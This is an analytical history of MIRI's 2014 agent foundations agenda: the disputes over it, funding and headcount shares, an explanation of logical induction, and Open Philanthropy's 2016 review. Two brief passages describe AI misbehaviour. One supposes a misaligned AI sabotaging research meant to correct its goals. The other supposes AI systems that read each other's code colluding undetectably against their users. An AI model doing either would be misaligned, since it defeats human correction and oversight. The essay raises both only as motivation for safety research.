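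By 2014, MIRI had some evidence that its problems were tractable, because it was producing results. One was a model in which some programs that can read each other's source code cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without letting others exploit them. Soares and Fallenstein were less sure that anyone could solve the problems completely. Logical induction later handled logical uncertainty much better than anything available in 2014. Open Philanthropy reviewed the research in 2016 and raised the separate question of how valuable such progress was.

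Few people were working on the agenda's topics. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which they considered essential to very reliable software, because it already had an active research community. But alignment research on learned systems was nearly as neglected, so this criterion did not single out agent foundations. When Steinhardt said at the meeting that people would have strong incentives to get AI systems' values right, Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, and Steinhardt didn't know of anyone. He did know of nearby work in which a program watches an expert drive and infers what the driver is trying to achieve, which gave research on learned systems at least one place to start.

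Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI research, and that a more intuitive list might give more weight to restricting AI systems or teaching them values. They argued that engineers might build a powerful system without this theory but would need it to build an aligned one. That argument depends on whether engineers can align systems they don't understand in this formal sense, which is the point in dispute.

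The argument about delegation is stronger. A capable AI could improve computer vision even if its goals were bad, because better vision would help it achieve almost any goal. The same system would have reason to sabotage research on correcting its goals. People therefore need some understanding of alignment before they can delegate alignment research to AI. How much they need depends on how far they can trust and check the early systems, and Soares and Fallenstein allow that sufficiently trustworthy ones could do part of the research. How to establish that trust is therefore also a research problem, and people could study it without a complete theory of agency.

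Together, the premises make a good case for having some people work on basic theory in 2014. The case for making it the main programme of one of the field's few organisations is weaker. It depends on the alternatives being premature or unlikely to help, and MIRI did not show this for research on learned systems. In Kitcher's model, a small group may put everyone on one method, but only if that method is the most promising.

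### Did MIRI expect hand-built AI?

The main objection to the agenda is that MIRI prepared for the wrong kind of AI. Engineers now train large neural networks instead of writing out a system's goals and reasoning. A theory of how an agent should reason may be of little use to people who can't build that reasoning into their systems.

Yudkowsky underestimated neural networks. Discussing the enthusiasm for them in earlier decades, he said in the MIRI transcript, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt answered that neural networks were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished the older networks from deep belief networks, an early type of deep learning, which he thought had better theoretical foundations and internal workings that were easier to understand. He believed researchers no longer liked systems they didn't understand.

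But he did not believe in conventional hand-coded AI either. In 2008 he had written that traditional symbolic systems would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. When Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system based on statistical learning, Yudkowsky was broadly content, as long as that part only formed beliefs and did not decide what to do. He was much more worried about a system that learned its policies directly and used them to modify itself. He said it might take another 50 years of research to get anything useful out of such a system safely.

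The agenda also allowed for systems that learn human values. Soares and Fallenstein compared these values to the appearance of a cat, which is too complicated to write down as a rule but which a system might learn from examples. They warned that a system trained on pictures of happy people might come to value mechanical dolls that imitate happiness. They also expected that people might build superintelligence out of "poorly understood heuristics", and thought it unlikely that anyone could align such a system.

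MIRI wanted a careful project to design a safe system from the beginning, with learned parts inside a structure that people understood. This plan was not simply a prediction that the first powerful AI would be hand-built, and Muehlhauser expected something closer to the opposite. Yudkowsky had little hope of handing useful results to an ordinary AI project once its system was nearly finished, so the plan depended on a careful project being able to compete with projects that trained whatever worked. That was a much riskier assumption than the claim that powerful AI would be dangerous.

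The writer Clara Collier makes a related criticism in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She says that the systems in Yudkowsky's older writings were hand-coded and that he was sceptical of neural networks for years, as mainstream researchers had been at first. She credits him with admitting the mistake, but objects that MIRI's central argument has not changed even though everything about how people build AI has. One reason the book gives for expecting strange goals is that developers "grow" AI systems instead of crafting them, but Yudkowsky already expected strange goals when he assumed that people would craft them. Collier adds that current systems learn from human writing, which might make their goals less alien.

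MIRI employees reply that the argument never depended on the architecture. Max Harms writes in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or a process that would reliably arrive at them, and that deep learning has not solved this older problem. Duncan Sabien says that, as he understands Yudkowsky's position, the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning is a side issue. On his reading, Yudkowsky was arguing that alignment would be hard even if people understood every part of the machine, and so harder if they didn't.

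This is a reasonable defence of MIRI's warning about AI, which is the main target of Collier's criticism, but a much weaker defence of MIRI's research agenda. Powerful AI could be dangerous whatever its architecture, but the most useful safety research could still depend heavily on the architecture. If people can't choose how a system reasons, they may gain more from methods for finding what it has learned than from a better account of how it ought to reason.

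To defend the agenda on these grounds, MIRI's side would have to show either that solutions to the agenda's problems help with learned systems, or that the theory had a realistic chance of leading to a different and competitive way of building AI. A convincing example of the first would be a result in decision theory or Vingean reflection that engineers could use to decide what to train for, what to look for inside a network, or which kind of system not to build. Repeating that alignment is hard would not be enough, because the difficulty of a problem doesn't show that a particular line of research helps with it.

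Even if Yudkowsky was wrong about neural networks, critics would need to identify work on learned systems that a small group could have done in 2013 or 2014, and explain why people at the time should have expected it to be more useful than the theory. Inferring people's goals from their behaviour and making networks easier to understand are plausible candidates, since the participants discussed both at the October 2013 meeting. Critics would also need to show that lessons from the small networks of the time would have applied to much more capable ones.

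## How much of the field worked on agent foundations

The alignment field could only have settled on agent foundations too early if much of the field worked on them. In 2014 much of it did, because MIRI did nearly all of the full-time technical research. At the end of 2016 MIRI still employed about half of a very small technical workforce, but it accounted for only about a quarter of organisations' spending on AI safety, and other groups were publishing more. MIRI's influence on newcomers is harder to measure and may have been greater than its budget suggests.

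### Money

The most complete estimates of spending are in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). They cover organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, including those working on strategy and policy. They leave out computer scientists who had other reasons for studying related subjects, such as software verification.

In 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, did almost all of this work. Together they spent $1.75 million, and each did about half of the research. FHI mostly studied "macrostrategy", broad questions about humanity's long-term prospects, and did little technical work. MIRI therefore had roughly half of the field's money and nearly all of the money for technical research.

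Total spending almost quadrupled over the next two years. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, reports that MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. AI Impacts gives MIRI's 2016 budget as $1.75 million.

| Year | Spending on AI safety | MIRI's spending | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | roughly half | about 50% |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | $1.65 million | 50% |
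| 2016 | $6.56 million | $1.75 million | 27% |

These shares are upper limits for agent foundations, because MIRI also paid for administration and outreach and, in 2016, began some work on machine learning.

Although MIRI's budget grew slightly in 2016, its share fell by almost half because new money went to other approaches. This made the field more diverse, but it was not a healthy correction in the sense used here, since no result or argument had persuaded funders to give up on agent foundations.

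Much of the new money came through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit. In January 2015 FLI published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk then committed $10 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* reports that nearly 300 teams applied for grants and 37 were to share about $7 million. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a total of $6.5 million. If the recipients spent 37% of the $6.5 million in 2016, as AI Impacts assumed, they spent about $2.4 million, more than MIRI's whole budget.

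At least two of the 37 projects took up problems from MIRI's agenda. MIRI's own project, led by Fallenstein, covered error tolerance, realistic world-models and cooperation between agents. Another team planned to build software for the self-referential reasoning that the successor problem requires, because existing tools made the partial solutions hard to implement.

Fallenstein's grant was $250,000, less than 4% of the $6.5 million total. Agent foundations had a larger share of the alignment money, because FLI also paid for work on autonomous weapons, legal liability and the future of employment. If only a third of the total went to alignment, Fallenstein's grant would be about 12% of the alignment money, which is still a small share.

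The other projects also help answer a question that the argument over the 2014 agenda left open: what else could a small group have done at the time? Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, proposed studying systems guided by what a human operator would have done if involved in the decision. Owain Evans wanted to infer people's preferences from their choices without assuming that people plan well or stick to their plans. Thomas Dietterich proposed machine learning systems that would notice unfamiliar situations, act cautiously and turn to people for help.

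None of these ideas seems to have depended on a technical advance made in 2015, so a small group could probably have started on them a year or two earlier. This weakens the defence that theory was the only technical work available, but it doesn't show that the alternatives were better. Some of the nearly 300 applicants may also have been describing their existing research in terms that would appeal to a new funder.

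### Full-time researchers

At the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows and was still the largest group doing technical safety research, according to AI Impacts. Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers. The estimate for OpenAI and Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, was between 0.5 and 1.5. Taking the middle of each range, and assuming that the last estimate applies to each laboratory separately, MIRI's share was

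7 / (7 + 3.5 + 1 + 1) = 7 / 12.5 = 56%.

The ends of the ranges put MIRI's share at 50% and 64%. Most of DeepMind's safety researchers had only just arrived, so MIRI's share would have been higher for most of the year.

This calculation counts everyone at MIRI as working on agent foundations and leaves out universities. Changing either assumption makes a large difference. MIRI's plan to spend half its research time on machine learning would halve its share. If 20 of the 37 FLI teams each had one person working half-time on alignment, universities would add the equivalent of ten full-time researchers. That figure is only an illustration, but it is modest for a programme of this size.

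| Who counts | All MIRI researchers on agent foundations | Half of MIRI's time on agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI and the three company laboratories | 56% | 28% |
| The same, plus ten academic researchers | 31% | 16% |

The first column is probably more accurate for 2016, because MIRI had barely started on its second agenda. Agent foundations was therefore the largest programme, with between a third and a little over half of the researchers. Its share would be far smaller if the count included every computer scientist who worked on making software reliable or inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

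The University of Oxford announced in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that a new grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. MIRI could still have had the largest technical group, because much of FHI's work was on strategy and policy.

A share of 56% is not excessive in itself, since the best plan in the example based on Kitcher's model put eight of ten researchers on one method. We can't tell from the share whether agent foundations was the right method to favour. But the headcounts were so small that the balance of the whole field would have shifted if two or three researchers had changed their minds, or if one laboratory had hired a new team.

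At least one observer saw the concentration as a problem at the time. The 2017 article for AI Impacts called MIRI's agenda the largest coherent research project in the field. Its author recommended diversifying the field's approaches by training AI researchers to lead work on other agendas, especially *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities. The recommendation did not rest on a claim that MIRI's research had failed.

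### Publications

Agent foundations was less prominent in the published literature. In *AI safety*, a statistical study of publications, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found that research activity had risen significantly since 2015, while new funders and company laboratories were entering the field.

In 2016 MIRI researchers wrote or co-wrote at least eight papers, about five of them on problems in highly reliable agent design. One of the five, on agents that can learn to predict one another, had a lead author from outside MIRI, Jan Leike. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits the institute's grant recipients with 43 peer-reviewed papers that year. MIRI was one of the recipients, so the two counts may overlap, and many of the 43 papers were not about alignment. Still, MIRI clearly did not produce most of the research that the new safety money paid for.

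Counting papers also understates MIRI's output. A mathematical result may take years and appear as one long paper, while an experimental group can publish several short ones. MIRI also released much of its work as technical reports and online posts, which a count of peer-reviewed papers would miss.

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022) avoids part of this problem by including forum posts. In it, Kirchner and colleagues used a computer to group alignment texts by similarity, without defining the groups in advance, and then labelled the five groups that resulted. The group they called "alignment foundations" contains 988 texts, or 31% of the 3,201 in all five. Their counts by source add up to only 2,845, which would make the share 35%.

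About a third of the collection was on foundations, but this group is closer to agent foundations in the broad sense than to the 2014 agenda. Texts can resemble each other because they discuss agency in general, even if their writers had no interest in MIRI's list of problems. A short post also counts as much as a long paper. The share depends on which texts were included too, and Kirchner and colleagues took some of their papers from an earlier literature review, along with that reviewer's judgement of what belonged to the field.

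The collection also includes work from as late as 2022, when the field was many times larger than in 2014, so the share in the early years could have been much higher. The result is also some evidence against the opposite worry, that alignment researchers dropped basic theory altogether once they could experiment on learning systems, since people were still writing about it in the later years. However, writing a forum post takes much less commitment than pursuing a research career.

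### Prestige and newcomers

A small group can lead a field if newcomers get their ideas of what matters from it. MIRI had more of this influence than you would expect from a group with seven research fellows. Yudkowsky's essays had drawn many of its best recruits, and Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had "inspired, assisted, and/or incubated" other researchers doing useful work.

MIRI had also given substantial early support to CFAR, the organisation that took over its work on rationality, and to SPARC, a summer training programme in applied rationality. The Future of Life Institute recommended $111,757 for CFAR to teach rationality skills to AI researchers and $88,050 for SPARC. MIRI also sponsored workshops where outsiders could work on its research problems. One led to a paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues on when a rational agent would change its own goals.

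These programmes could have spread MIRI's assumptions unintentionally, but the people who ran them did not all share its views. The summer programme's grant went to Jacob Steinhardt, who had argued against much of the case for agent foundations at the October 2013 meeting. A student who came to alignment through that programme could have heard strong objections to MIRI's approach from the start.

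People could also enter the field by routes that had little to do with MIRI's agenda. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* describes an internship programme in AI safety and machine learning, which Evans had expanded. AI Impacts expected the FLI projects to train people whom larger research centres could later hire. In August 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with more than $5 million in initial funding. Its researchers were interested in how machines could learn what people want.

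In 2013 or 2014, someone who wanted a full-time job in technical alignment research had almost nowhere to go except MIRI. People could have worked on MIRI's problems for that reason alone, which would have concentrated the field on agent foundations even if researchers didn't agree on its value.

One group of outsiders, at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, did call formal proof "the prevailing tendency" in work on how a self-improving system could stay benevolent. The phrase comes from their summary of a project on this question, for which they sought a grant from the Future of Life Institute. They argued that proofs rely on unrealistic assumptions about the world and run into the Löbian obstacle. They preferred to let a system make small, reversible changes to itself and keep only those that experience supported.

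This is useful evidence because it comes from researchers outside MIRI with their own approach. But grant applicants have a reason to make a rival approach sound dominant, and the IDSIA researchers were discussing only self-improving systems. FLI funded them, so at least one competing approach still got support.

Among AI researchers in general, MIRI had much less prestige. The open letter, printed as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), had nearly 7,000 signatures when it went to press. Of the more than 100 early signatories it lists, five worked at MIRI. The others included Russell, the founders of DeepMind, and leading machine-learning researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories supported research in economics, law, philosophy, computer security, formal methods and many branches of AI, without singling out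 agent foundations.

The letter shows that by 2015 a newcomer could find eminent people who supported many kinds of safety research, although signing took little effort and most signatories did not go on to work on alignment. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. If so, MIRI may have narrowed the field by putting off people who would have brought other methods, which is different from persuading them to adopt its own.

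It is harder to tell whether newcomers who did join the field deferred to MIRI. Deferring would mean giving up or never trying an approach they thought promising because people at MIRI thought little of it. Christiano clearly did not defer. He collaborated with MIRI researchers, then pursued his own approach and later joined OpenAI. Steinhardt knew MIRI's arguments well and still disagreed with many of them.

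But neither is typical. Both could already develop and defend their own research ideas, and both received grants. Someone who abandoned an idea after a discouraging conversation would leave no paper or grant application, so lists of successful researchers make deference look rarer than it was.

MIRI's most lasting influence may have been on how people described the problem. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI was among the first to describe the value alignment problem in great detail, and knew of in-depth writing by MIRI on it from as early as 2001. A researcher could reject every topic in the 2014 agenda and still picture the danger as a highly capable agent pursuing the wrong goal. That picture may be correct, and many people may have accepted it because they found the arguments convincing. But if it was too narrow, new money and new methods would not have been enough to correct it.

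## Logical induction, the programme's best-known result

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI announced it in September 2016, less than two years after Soares and Fallenstein listed logical uncertainty among the agenda's open problems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a standard for this kind of reasoning and describes an algorithm that meets it. The result is the clearest example of MIRI making progress on a problem from its own list, so it is a good test of what such progress was worth.

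### What ordinary probability theory assumes

Suppose a computer is about to print either 0 or 1. If the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, you can't work it out by thinking, but if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, you could with enough time. Bayes' rule deals well with uncertainty about the coin, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the digit.

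The trouble comes from the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in logic every statement implies every mathematical truth. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit. To follow the rules exactly, an agent would already have to know all the logical consequences of its beliefs. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

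One repair is to apply the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B. But an agent needs a probability before the proof, and this repair doesn't determine which one to assign.

A standard argument for the rules of probability has the same weakness. People whose probabilities break the rules will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also take money from anyone who hasn't, so only someone who knew all of mathematics would be safe from every bookmaker. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the idea of betting, but considered only bookmakers with limited computing power and required only that these bookmakers could not win without limit.

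### Prices and traders

"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary market in mathematical statements. Every day a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.70 represents a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a theorem-prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.

The traders are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its orders on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as n² or n³.

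Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50, and a trader buys one share every day. If the prover proves the statement on day 10, the trader has never had more than $4.50 at risk. After 100 days it is $50 ahead, and its profit keeps growing. A very simple program can therefore exploit a reasoner who leaves the price at $0.50.

Other statements never pay out, because the prover can't settle them. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's shares in every "world" that is still possible. Each such world assigns true or false to every statement, follows the rules of "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with everything proved so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all the worlds possible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor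 is a computable series of daily prices that meets this criterion.

Valuing shares in this way also penalises inconsistent prices for statements that nobody can settle. Suppose the prover can show that at least one of two statements is true, but can't prove either. A trader buys ten shares in one at $0.20 and ten in the other at $0.30, for $5 in total. Once the prover has shown that at least one is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every possible world.

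### How the algorithm finds its prices

The algorithm works by simulating the traders and choosing prices that leave them almost nothing to gain.

1. It goes through a list of all efficient traders and brings one more into the market each day.
2. It runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks any order that could lose more than the copy's budget.
3. It combines all the orders into those of a single trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list and to copies with larger budgets.
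4. It searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whichever statements turn out to be true.

The *k*th trader's copy with budget *b* has weight 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾, so the combined trader would lose only $2 if every copy lost its whole budget. If any one trader could make unlimited gains from a limited risk, the combined trader would too, because the others could not lose enough to cancel those gains. But the combined trader can never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1 in total, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

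The proof that suitable prices exist starts with any list of prices. It raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, but stops at $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, for each share, the trader either does nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0, and none of these can make a profit. The algorithm tries one list after another until it finds one close enough to an unchanged list.

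Brouwer's theorem applies only if the traders' orders change without sudden jumps as prices change, so Garrabrant and colleagues make this a condition. The statement "the price of this statement today is below $0.50" shows why it matters. The statement is true at any price below $0.50, so a trader should buy it, and false at $0.50 or above, so a trader should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling, it would trade at every price, but if its orders change gradually, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

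### An example with the digits of pi

Suppose the market prices statements of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" at $0.30, for digits so distant that the prover needs a very long time to reach them. A trader that sells a share receives $0.30 and has to pay out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains $0.20 on average, or about $200 over 1,000 digits. It can limit its risk by waiting for the prover to settle each digit before selling a share in another.

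The price can't keep returning to $0.30, because this trader would then make unlimited gains. If the price were $0.05, a trader could make money by buying. The market therefore has to price later digits ever closer to $0.10. This assumes that no efficient method can predict the digits better. If one could, some trader would use it, and the prices would come to reflect its predictions.

A market with only two traders, both with the same weight, shows how the algorithm corrects a bad price. At price *p*, one trader buys 0.5 − p shares and the other buys 0.1 − p, where a negative number means selling. Their orders cancel out when

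(0.5 − p) + (0.1 − p) = 0,

so the price is $0.30. The more optimistic trader then buys 0.2 of a share in each digit and loses an average of $0.04. At that rate it would use up a budget of $1 after about 25 digits. As its money runs out, the algorithm shrinks its orders and the price moves towards $0.10.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant arrived at the criterion while working on a problem MIRI had described about six months earlier. MIRI had stated two separate aims for reasoning about unproved mathematics: to recognise patterns in what can be proved, and to make sensible statistical guesses about everything else. Logical inductors do both, and many other useful properties follow from the same criterion. Most of the proofs show that an efficient trader could exploit the prices if they lacked the property in question.

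The price of every statement eventually settles. If a price kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least $0.20 each time. The final prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability. Proved statements end up at $1, and if A implies B, the final price of B is at least that of A.

An algorithm that Demski published in 2012 had already achieved coherence in the limit, but logical inductors also learn patterns before the prover can confirm them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The prover can establish it for a particular input only by running the program. For large enough *n*, a logical inductor gives the claim about the *n*th input a probability close to 1 by day *n*, even if the prover would need much longer to check it. It also learns to make the probabilities of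 the three possible outputs add up to about 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

Logical inductors are also well calibrated. Of the statements they give a probability of about 80%, about 80% turn out to be true, provided that this proportion settles down as the statements accumulate. Sometimes it doesn't. Suppose the statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group has its own distant digit of pi, which makes every statement in the group true if it is even and false if it is odd. The right probability for each statement is 50%, but long runs of true or false statements will often push the proportion that are true far from 50%.

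The self-trust theorem relates most closely to the agenda's problem of trusting a smarter successor. Suppose you ask a logical inductor how probable a statement is, given that it will later consider the statement more than 95% likely. It will eventually learn to answer with at least about 95%, even if it now thinks the statement improbable. As MIRI explained, this formally supports the idea that agents can be reasonably confident in their own future reasoning, despite the limits that Gödel's theorems place on proof.

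This falls short of solving the successor problem, because the theorem covers a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs, not its trust in the actions of a different agent. But it does show that probabilities allow a kind of self-trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out for proofs. Similarly, a logical inductor that uses ordinary arithmetic comes to expect that no proof up to any given length will produce a contradiction, although it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent.

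### The limits of the result

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". One reason is the amount of computation needed to find prices. If the traders' orders involve 50 statements, the algorithm has to check each list of prices it tries against 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) combinations of true and false. It also has to simulate a growing number of traders. Restricting the market to faster traders would reduce the computation, but the prices would then not reflect patterns that only slower traders could find.

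A deeper limitation is that the guarantees apply only in the long run. A logical inductor learns each pattern eventually, but not necessarily by any particular day. You could replace all its prices with zeros on day 23, or on any finite number of days, including every day on which someone might use it, and it would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove their theorems for the prices their algorithm computes, but the bounds on how quickly those prices improve are poor.

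"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from a reasoner that is uncertain about logical claims. The algorithm has 12 of these. One that it lacks is that belief in a general law should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more and more of its instances. No algorithm could have that property along with some of the others, so its absence isn't a fault of this one. The algorithm is also inefficient and has no way to concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision.

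Another property on the list is giving sensible answers about things that are logically impossible, and Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear how well the algorithm does this. This matters for agent foundations because Emmy faces such a question when she chooses between the five-dollar and ten-dollar notes. Logical induction gives her a better way to form beliefs about mathematics, but it doesn't specify how to use those beliefs to choose.

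*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the result, calls it a "partial solution". It adds that it is hard to see how the algorithm updates its beliefs, and that someone might find a more principled account of this. But the researchers designed the algorithm to meet only two of the requirements, that the probabilities be computable and that no efficient trader be able to exploit them, and the other ten followed from these. That is good evidence that they had found a natural definition and not just an algorithm that happened to pass a list of tests.

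### What it did for alignment

MIRI's supporters heard the result described as a step towards safe AI. *Andrew Critch*, the notice for a 2016 conference talk by one of the co-authors, is subtitled "Logical induction — progress in AI alignment". But a logical inductor has beliefs and no goals. Better beliefs about mathematics would help an agent pursue bad goals as well as good ones, so any benefit for alignment had to come from what researchers could later do with the theory.

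In the seminar slides *Logical Induction*, Critch (2016) argues that the result would help people think about agents with limited computing power. Critch points out that the standard tools for reasoning about incentives and competition, such as game theory, assume agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Researchers developed the tools that way because they had good models of such agents. With a good model of limited agents, they could rebuild those tools and ask new questions about alignment. This is a reasonable argument for basic research, but the benefits would come only after several further steps, each of which could fail.

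Someone deciding at the end of 2016 whether to continue with agent foundations could fairly have found the result encouraging. It showed that a small team could make real progress on one of the agenda's problems, and it later counted in MIRI's favour with Open Philanthropy. It's hard to accuse MIRI of ignoring contrary evidence in the year its programme produced its best result. But the result did much less to answer the other main doubt about the agenda, whether solving its problems would help align real systems.

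Researchers did take some of the further steps. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses the gap between beliefs and decisions. It develops a theory of rational choice for agents that can't work out every logical consequence, and studies what happens when several such agents interact. Demski was at MIRI, while Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon, so the subject had also attracted researchers outside the institute.

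People who work on closely related problems also think highly of logical induction. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty, and uses it as a starting point for a different question, how to set up bets on claims that no observation or proof will ever settle. This is evidence of the result's mathematical quality, but not much evidence of its value for AI safety.

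*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the field's problems, connects logical induction to safety more directly. One of its topics is programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. In the simplest version, a program cooperates if it can prove within a time limit that the other will cooperate too. With logical induction, it could instead assign a probability to the other's cooperation and revise it while still looking for a proof. This matters for safety because AI systems that can inspect one another might collude against the people they work for, in ways that people can't detect. *Math for AI safety* describes most of this area as unexplored, ten years after the original result.

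All three of these later works are theoretical. The 2016 algorithm is far too slow to run inside a deployed AI system, and Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it for practical use. Its ideas could still influence practical methods, but that influence would be hard to trace, because part of the approach, giving more weight to models with better records, was already familiar to engineers. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm closely resembles ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models and were already common in machine learning.

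## Open Philanthropy's review of the research in 2016

In 2016, while considering a large grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy carried out the most thorough outside review of agent foundations. Most reviewers found the mathematics competent but unimpressive, and Open Philanthropy's advisors doubted the research would do much to make AI safe. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, and by the end of 2020 had given it more than $14 million in total.

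### How the review worked

Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, led the investigation. MIRI put forward five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, since that work would show what MIRI might gain by hiring more people. Recent work was also less likely to involve Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and was now one of the reviewers.

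All five results belonged to highly reliable agent design. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a program can reason about programs like itself. The reviewers included four technical advisors: Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, a researcher at Google Brain. Two advisors read each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student to judge how new, difficult and significant the work was.

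Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety, partly through long conversations with MIRI's staff. Finally, Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors met for a day to compare their impressions.

The advisors had their own views about what alignment research should look like. Steinhardt, Amodei and Karnofsky had argued against much of the case for agent foundations at the October 2013 meeting. Karnofsky was now Open Philanthropy's executive director and took part in the decision. All four advisors had also just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed a different agenda. On the other hand, Dewey had worked with MIRI before, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

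The fifth result, logical induction, was the programme's best, but it got no outside review. MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing a presentation.

### What the reviewers thought of the papers

Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). They vary more than the overall verdict suggests.

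"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was the best received paper. It presents a tool for HOL, a formal logic that some proof-checking software uses, and addresses a version of the successor problem. The tool supports reasoning about a program that checks proofs about its next version, which checks proofs about the version after that, and so on for any number of versions chosen in advance. Each extra version requires a stronger assumption about how large sets can be. This resembles the line of agents that starts with T₁₀.

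The outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and noted that nobody had yet tried the method on real self-updating software. One advisor thought this was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb rather than mainly by proving theorems. Another rated it about as promising as other proposals in the field. This advisor thought its assumptions were somewhat less likely to hold, but that the case for its relevance was stronger if they did.

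"Inductive Coherence" describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them. For example, if two statements are known to rule each other out, their probabilities add up to at most 1. One outside reviewer couldn't see why the properties the method guaranteed were the right ones. The guarantees also concern the long run, and the reviewer suspected that someone who had to act soon couldn't tell how far the current probability was from the final one.

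An advisor raised a similar problem about safety. A system could meet the paper's standard and still be wrongly certain of something when it acts, while a system that overlooks some patterns can be safe if it is as uncertain as it should be. The advisor preferred research on algorithms already in use, such as Q-learning, a common way of training systems by reward. Q-learning tends to overestimate the reward its actions will bring, and researchers had developed a version that corrects this.

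The third paper, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", is about predicting the results of computations when the answers take longer and longer to arrive. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and found gaps in MIRI's proof. The gap between these estimates shows how rough such judgements are, but neither estimate describes a major result.

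### The overall verdict

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion "particularly tentative", and some of its advisors thought versions of the approach could be very valuable if MIRI pursued them well.

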